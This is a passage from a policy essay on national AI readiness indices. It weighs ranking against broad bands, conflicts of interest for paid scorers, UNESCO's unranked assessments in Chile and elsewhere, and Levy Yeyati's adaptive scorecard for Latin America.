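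An audit like this might also have missed the altered data in Doing Business, since staff can change figures without making them look implausible. The auditors are not fully independent either, because they suggest changes to the innovation index before its compilers calculate the final ranks. They are therefore partly judging a method they helped to shape.

### Bands instead of ranks

Lagüera González and colleagues advise readers to look at each economy's range as well as its rank, especially when comparing one year with the next, but newspapers rarely do so. Index compilers could make this advice harder to ignore by placing economies in a few broad bands instead of ranking them.

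Grouping countries into bands would remove much of the reward for small gains. In the Oxford Insights index, about three more points would move Malaysia from 38th to 29th, a rise that any ministry would announce. If both positions fell in the same band, the government would have no rise to announce and less reason to rush out a system before the next edition. But a government making slow progress on safeguards would also get no public credit for years.

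Governments near the boundary between two bands would still feel pressure, and the response to the US trafficking watch list suggests that it can be strong. A compiler could use this pressure by requiring a minimum safeguards score for the top band, so that no government could enter it through launches alone. Governments just below the line would lobby hard, so the compiler would need to publish its criteria and be willing to apply them to a powerful country. Malaysia's 2015 promotion in the trafficking rankings suggests how difficult it can be to resist such pressure.

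### Who pays for the score

A low score is more useful when it comes with advice, which some publishers provide. The World Governments Summit, an annual meeting in Dubai, and the consultancy Bain & Company launched a readiness tool for government bodies. According to a statement carried by Zawya, users get a "customised roadmap" and a scorecard that compares them with their peers.

A firm that scores governments and also sells them advice has a reason to choose indicators that its advice can improve within a short contract. A government can launch a chatbot in months, while an appeals system may take years to earn people's trust. There is no evidence that Bain chose its indicators this way. A publisher could remove the suspicion by refusing paid work from any government it scores, or reduce it by naming its clients and letting a separate body set the scores. Neither rule would stop a former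 employee from selling the same advice through another company.

Without clients, compilers need another source of money. Donors including Japan's government, the European Commission and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation pay for many of the unranked assessments by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The McGovern Foundation also supported the OECD.AI Index. Donors have their own interests, but they do not gain directly when a particular country scores well.

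State auditors could also assess safeguards, because taxpayers already fund them and they can usually demand official files. In the State Comptroller of Israel's *2026 Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), 12 audit offices compared their countries' preparedness using more than 92 shared questions. The audit ran from May 2024 to December 2025, which is too slow for a yearly ranking but gives auditors time to find out whether a safeguard works.

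### UNESCO's assessments

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 and asked for a way to assess how ready they were to follow it. The result, the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), is a long questionnaire on law, society, education, the economy and technology. An independent consultant or research organisation completes it with a team from government, universities, business and civil society. The country then gets a report and a roadmap. The stated aim is "not to rank countries against each other".

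Many of the questions go beyond whether a document exists. After asking about a law or policy, the questionnaire usually asks whether anyone has assessed its efficacy. It also asks:

- whether the government tells people when AI systems profile them or make decisions about them in public services
- whether courts or regulators can request information about how a system works
- whether the national AI strategy requires impact assessments before deployment in certain fields
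- whether that strategy has a budget

If the welfare ministry's country answered the questionnaire honestly, its answers would show that nobody had assessed whether the right of appeal worked. They might not show the 80-week queue, because the questionnaire covers a whole country rather than individual systems. Reports on different countries are also hard to compare. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes the method as a diagnostic process, not a fixed scheme for comparing policies.

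By November 2025 the assessment was under way in more than 70 countries (UNESCO, 2025). Chile was the first to finish. Its assessment was meant to help update the national AI policy, according to Foresight Consulting (2024), which gathered the information with Chile's science ministry. When the government presented the new policy in May 2024, the science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, said the results had been key to finding gaps in governance, UNESCO reported. The ministry used the method to update the policy's section on governance and ethics, according to a legal guide by Magliona, Reyes and Lisoni (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*.

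This is good evidence that an unranked assessment can influence policy, although Chile's government had already decided to revise its policy. As with India and Doing Business, the assessment probably affected what a willing government did more than whether it acted. The effect on the public is less clear. More than 100 Chilean public services were already using AI, according to Marca Chile (2024), the country's promotion agency. In May 2024 the government introduced a bill to regulate AI systems according to their risk, but according to the OECD's *Bill Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), it was still a bill two years later.

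Less has followed elsewhere so far. The International Science Council (2026) reported that Namibia had completed the assessment but still had no national AI strategy in February 2026. The OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) found that Cambodia also lacked a final strategy and that responsibility was split among its institutions. The lack of a strategy isn't necessarily a failure, because a government under no pressure to score points can take its time writing one it intends to follow.

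Nobody has compared countries that have taken part in UNESCO's assessment with similar ones that have not. Researchers could do so, because countries complete the assessment in different years, just as they entered the trafficking report in different years. But governments volunteer for the assessment, so those that take part may already care more about safeguards. The UN Development Programme's country assessments would provide more cases. Its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 of them, and ten more are in progress.

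### Levy Yeyati's adaptive scorecard

Levy Yeyati wants to let each country choose part of what it measures. Under his adaptive index, every country would assess the same foundations, such as digital infrastructure, skills and capable institutions, along with its ability to learn and to cope with crises. It would then add modules for innovation, economic growth, social resilience or development, depending on its goals. Government, business and civil society would agree on the weights, and the country would measure its progress against its own targets. Uruguay, for example, could aim to close gaps in its digital government rather than to outperform Estonia.

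His plan begins with a 12-month pilot among volunteer countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) and two other regional institutions would give technical help but not score the countries. In the second and third years, the scheme would expand to 30 to 50 countries and train their statistics offices. Permanent institutions would follow in the fourth and fifth years.

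The IDB published a revised version of the idea in March 2026, in which Levy Yeyati calls it a scorecard. On 17 June the bank approved $600,000 to develop it through a project called *Adaptive AI Readiness Scorecard for Latin America and the Caribbean* (IDB, 2026).

The scorecard would stop governments competing for rank, but it would not necessarily protect anyone. Fairness tests and the enforcement of rights belong mainly to the social resilience module, which a government could leave out. The IDB project's three objectives concern better diagnosis, obstacles to developing and adopting AI, and knowledge of new technology, and none mentions safeguards. One of Levy Yeyati's sample indicators is the share of social-protection programmes "using AI responsibly for targeting or fraud detection". The welfare ministry's model would count towards that share unless somebody checked that it was being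 used responsibly. Moving safeguards into the compulsory foundations would solve much of this, but governments would lose some of the freedom that is supposed to attract them.

Levy Yeyati also wants to keep the results separate from loan decisions, so that governments have no financial reason to exaggerate. The IDB lends to the governments it would be helping to assess, so it would need a firm rule against sharing the scorecard with its loan officers. He would also keep a conventional index with comparable scores and ranks alongside the scorecard, and governments could still compete for higher ranks on that index.

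### Whether governments would still pay attention

Uzbekistan's president could order officials to reach 50th place because Oxford Insights ranks countries. UNESCO's reports don't include ranks, so nobody can set such a target for them. Compilers also value being quoted, and the latest *Government AI Readiness Index* (2026) opens with its publisher saying it is delighted to have become "an authoritative reference in the global AI landscape". Replacing the ranks with long country reports might produce better advice, but fewer ministers might read it.

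As a compromise, the OECD publishes comparable scores for its member countries but states that the OECD.AI Index is "not intended as a country ranking". Readers can still use the scores to rank the countries.

Governments also quote unranked assessments, at least when the findings are flattering. MEA Tech Watch's *UNESCO releases global report on Bahrain’s AI readiness* presented the report as praise for Bahrain's progress. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* called El Salvador a regional leader. Such publicity puts little pressure on governments because they can repeat the praise and ignore the gaps listed in the assessment.

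Comparison with other countries seems to matter more to governments than an exact rank. The US trafficking report grades countries without ranking them individually, yet governments lobby American embassies over their grade because everyone can see which countries share it. An AI index with a few public bands and a minimum standard for safeguards could put some of the same pressure on governments.
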